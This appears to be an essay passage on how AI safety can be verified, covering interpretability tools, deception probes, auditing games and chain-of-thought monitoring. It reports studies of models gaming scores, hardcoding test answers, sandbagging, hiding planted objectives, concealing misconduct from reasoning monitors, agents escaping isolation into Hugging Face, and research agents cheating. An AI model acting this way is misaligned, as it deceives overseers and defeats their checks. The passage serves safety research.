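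In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This seems right, and it matters more now that models act as agents. Someone who uses a model to write a phishing email has a malicious purpose that the model can't detect, but an agent can use someone else's credentials to finish an ordinary task even when its user has no malicious purpose.

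Tests that put every model in the same scenarios also show large differences between models. The security company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in which they could get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* puts the rate at which they did so between 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Much of the difference must therefore come from the models themselves. Some of it could come from models recognising the tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

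Relying on restrictions in the surrounding system doesn't remove the need for verification either, because someone has to verify the restrictions. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but the isolation failed. However, whether a program can reach the internet depends on ordinary software and networks. Engineers can specify the restrictions they want and, as the work on seL4 shows, sometimes prove that the software enforces them.

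## Examining the internals of trained networks

Restricting a model's access limits the damage it can do, but doesn't reveal what it would do with more access. Researchers can look for the answer inside the network. They can inspect every weight and record every *activation*, the number a unit outputs. They can replay any run exactly if they fix the random choices and the order of the arithmetic, and they can change a single number to see the effect.

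Researchers routinely rerun a network with part of its internal state changed to see how the output changes, a method called *activation patching*. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers run it on the same sentence about Italy, copy some activations from that run into the France run, and check whether the answer changes to "Rome". If it does, those activations carried information about the country. Nobody can do the same experiment on an aircraft crew or a reactor site. After Three Mile Island, investigators could ask the operators why they had cut back the cooling, but they couldn't repeat that morning with the same people and a working indicator light.

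The difficulty of making sense of the numbers is therefore a bigger obstacle than the invisibility Brooks complained of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. Someone understands a network if she can use her knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

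Researchers have come close to this with very small networks. One network had learned to add numbers in a circle, as on a clock face, where 9 + 6 gives 3. It represented the numbers as waves and combined the waves, whereas a person would add 9 and 6, then subtract 12. Researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect. Unlike Worden's multiplication table, this network followed a rule much shorter than the list of its weights.

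### Three features in two numbers

Trying to read a larger network by finding out what each unit responds to usually fails, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has units. This is possible because few features are present at once.

Suppose two units have to record whether a text is in French, whether it is about cooking and whether it contains computer code. The network can give each feature its own direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

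French = (1, 0), cooking = (−0.5, 0.87), code = (−0.5, −0.87).

If several features are present, the network adds their numbers together. A later ReLU unit reads a feature by using the two numbers of that feature's direction as its weights, and it outputs zero if the total is negative.

| Features present | Stored numbers | Reading for French, cooking, code |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
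| Cooking | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| French and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When a text has only one of the three features, the network recovers that feature perfectly. In a French recipe, both features register at half strength, and a French recipe containing code looks the same as a text with none of the three. But if each feature independently occurs in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts in 10,000, so representing the third feature adds very little error.

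This arrangement makes the units hard to interpret. The first unit is −0.5 for both a recipe and a piece of code. Even both numbers together can be ambiguous, since (1, 0) could mean French at strength 1, or French at strength 2 with cooking and code at strength 1 each. A layer of a large model has thousands of dimensions, so it has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

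### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that tries to undo superposition. Its first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and its second layer tries to rebuild the activations from that list. In a common version, training reduces

rebuilding error + λ × sum of the latents,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. Both readings of (1, 0) rebuild it perfectly, but the latents add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so training favours the first. This is the right choice if features really are rare. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each latent most strongly and give it a label, such as "French".

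Sharkey and colleagues describe an autoencoder with 16 million latents applied to GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the model's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so the latents missed much of what GPT-4 uses. A bigger autoencoder would miss less, but at the extreme it would have one latent per example and explain nothing. The latents also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one.

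A *linear probe* is simpler. A researcher labels some examples, such as true and false statements, and records the network's activations on each. She then finds a weight for every activation so that

score = weighted sum of the activations + a constant

is high for true statements and low for false ones. The network itself stays the same. A probe finds only what she thought to look for, whereas an autoencoder might turn up something unexpected. It may also detect something that merely tends to accompany truth in her examples.

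Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on autoencoders with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the method that did best on trial data, first from the simpler methods alone and then with the autoencoder probes included. The autoencoder probes did best on the trial data in 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance on fresh data. They also didn't help when examples were scarce or wrongly labelled. This is a fair test of autoencoders as a replacement for probes, but someone had already named the concept in every task, so it provides little evidence about whether autoencoders can find unexpected concepts.

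### Probes for lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to recognise deceptive answers. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That might not be accurate enough for continuous monitoring. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain 100 deceptions. The probe would catch about 97 of them and also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. It would still be useful as a first filter, since a slower check would have to cover only about 1% of the answers.

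Later work casts doubt on what such probes detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They compared these answers with the models' ordinary ones, 8,916 in all, and found that many of eight earlier probes failed to pick out the falsehoods reliably. They count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie because it misinforms the user even if the model is acting, though one could object that acting isn't lying.

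Their other tests avoid that objection. In one, the instruction is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appears in round brackets, and a wrong answer, 11, appears in square ones. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth will score the wrong answer higher. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on examples that separated truth from obedience, and it passed all three tests. This suggests that much of the fault lay in the training examples, which is a methodological limit. But they designed both the probe and the tests, and the probe may miss other kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on types of lie they were not built to detect, particularly when nothing in the conversation reveals the lie.

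### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers can test an auditing method by hiding an objective in a model and asking people to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the programs that score answers during training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams found the objective. Seth and Sankarapu cite the exercise as evidence for interpretability because teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data, though access to the data may explain the difference.

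People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. This gives interpretability a trial that others can repeat and that has a clear result, which Nelson thought fast-moving fields need.

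With ordinary conversation alone, one of the agent's guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool had another AI model write a variety of text openings for the audited model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0% without using the audited model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. In their best case, they helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 investigations, up from 1, but two tools that did not use the internals reached 15.

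The agent is partly to blame. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might learn much more from the same tool.

On the models hardest to audit, the tools succeeded 22% of the time on average. An auditor who initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden behaviour should lower that to about 8% after one such search finds nothing, or to 4.5% if her tools succeed 58% of the time. Repeated searches add less evidence than independent ones would, because the agent tended to miss the same behaviours each time. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, since the narrow training that instils them can leave clear traces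 in the activations.

The agent also knew that every model was concealing something, which a real auditor wouldn't know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which concealed their abilities in tests, and a second team had to identify which ones. After 160 hours, the second team had classified one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three that concealed nothing. Probes correctly flagged one of the concealing models but also raised false alarms. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

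Removing the concealment was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer to a test question always restored full performance in the models that were concealing abilities. It sometimes improved the other models too, so it didn't show which models were concealing abilities. A developer who only needs to know what a model can do may not need that information. Taylor and colleagues warn, however, that concealment a model developed by itself might be harder to remove than the kind they had trained in. It might also be easier to detect, since nobody would have designed it to fool auditors.

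### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method gives its results in ordinary words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a slight change in a layer's activations affects the words a model later produces, and averaged this effect over a thousand prompts. Applying the average to the activations at a given moment yields a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them.

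While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, its list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A model that researchers had trained to exploit flawed scoring programs had "reward" and "bias" on its list, and one trained to write malicious code had "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, the list included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the activations behind those words, the model showed some malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. This is a promising response to evaluation awareness, because testers who can't build a perfectly realistic test may instead be able to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested.

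The readings are less useful for showing that an objective is absent. Gurnee and colleagues describe the method as approximate and incomplete, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic adds that most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts, doesn't involve these representations, and a harmful habit might not involve them either. The researchers also knew there was something to find in both of the models trained to misbehave.

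### Full explanation or useful parts

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. Seth and Sankarapu describe a "pragmatic turn", in which Google DeepMind moved away from reverse-engineering networks and towards any method that helps with practical tasks, while Anthropic continued more ambitious work. Pragmatists can point to probes, which take little compute and already catch many lies, although nobody can explain the networks they run on.

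The argument for a full explanation concerns claims that a network lacks something, such as a hidden objective. A tool that explains half of a network can't rule out such an objective in the other half, and for GPT-4 the unexplained part was large. Both sides could therefore be right about different uses. Partial tools are good enough for catching misconduct, but certifying that a model has no hidden objective would take an explanation much closer to complete.

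It is an open question whether anyone can produce such an account. Sharkey and colleagues list serious obstacles, including the lack of an agreed definition of a feature. Autoencoders also describe the activations without explaining how the weights compute them. Seth and Sankarapu interpret the review as suggesting that the main obstacles may be tractable in principle, but problems of that kind can still take fifty years to solve.

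Developers could also train networks that are easier to decompose, for example by allowing fewer connections between units. This would change the networks rather than improve the methods for examining them. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many attempts to train networks with readable activations have made the networks less capable, and superposition has reappeared.

Whichever approach succeeds, outside auditors would need access to the weights or activations to use it. Seth and Sankarapu point out that auditors usually lack this access.

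### Reasoning that models write down

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that needs many steps for a hard task may have to put some of its reasoning into text. A person or another AI model can read that text without special tools, and developers already use it to catch models cheating.

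But the text may not contain the real reasons for an answer. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring this reasoning valuable but "fragile". Training can make the monitoring less effective. For example, if developers penalise a model for writing about misconduct, it may learn to stop mentioning the misconduct while continuing to engage in it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence from written reasoning therefore depends on how developers design and train each model, and they can weaken it while trying to improve something else. Whereas a pressure test works on any boiler, a safety case that relies on written reasoning would have to show for each new model that the reasoning is still informative.

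Some safety experts were more worried about Astra's design than about Astra itself. The model uses a "looped" architecture, in which data can pass through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. Fortune (2026) reports their fear that other companies will take the technique further, until models do all of their reasoning where people can't see it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard might require developers to give up some efficiency, much as aircraft makers passed up more efficient designs that they couldn't yet trust.

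### Research by AI agents

AI has made proofs about software much cheaper to write, largely because a proof checker gives a reliable verdict on every attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried something similar with ten known faults in models, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, invented training methods and tried them on a small model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They could continue for up to 48 hours. On each of three to five benchmarks, they were scored by the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

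(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which the humans had proposed ideas. That comparison favours the agents, who could learn from their results and were judged on the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

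None of this eliminated the faults. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

Reducing a known fault is easier than verifying that no fault remains, because the agents need only a test that detects that fault and scores each attempt. Verifying that no fault remains would need a test for every possible fault, including those nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without benchmarks their agents have nothing to optimise against. Even for a known fault, when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

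The agents could try so many methods because each trial was short. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked for two days, five agents, each testing one method at a time, would complete only five trials in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. A monitor caught these cases, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

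Honest agents could still mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results people can't reliably judge. Agents might produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, with a systematic error that neither they nor the humans notice. Its developers would then release the model with unjustified confidence. Researchers can partly check automated auditors by planting a flaw in a model, such as a hidden objective, and seeing whether the auditors find it, but this only tests for the kinds of flaw that somebody thinks to plant.
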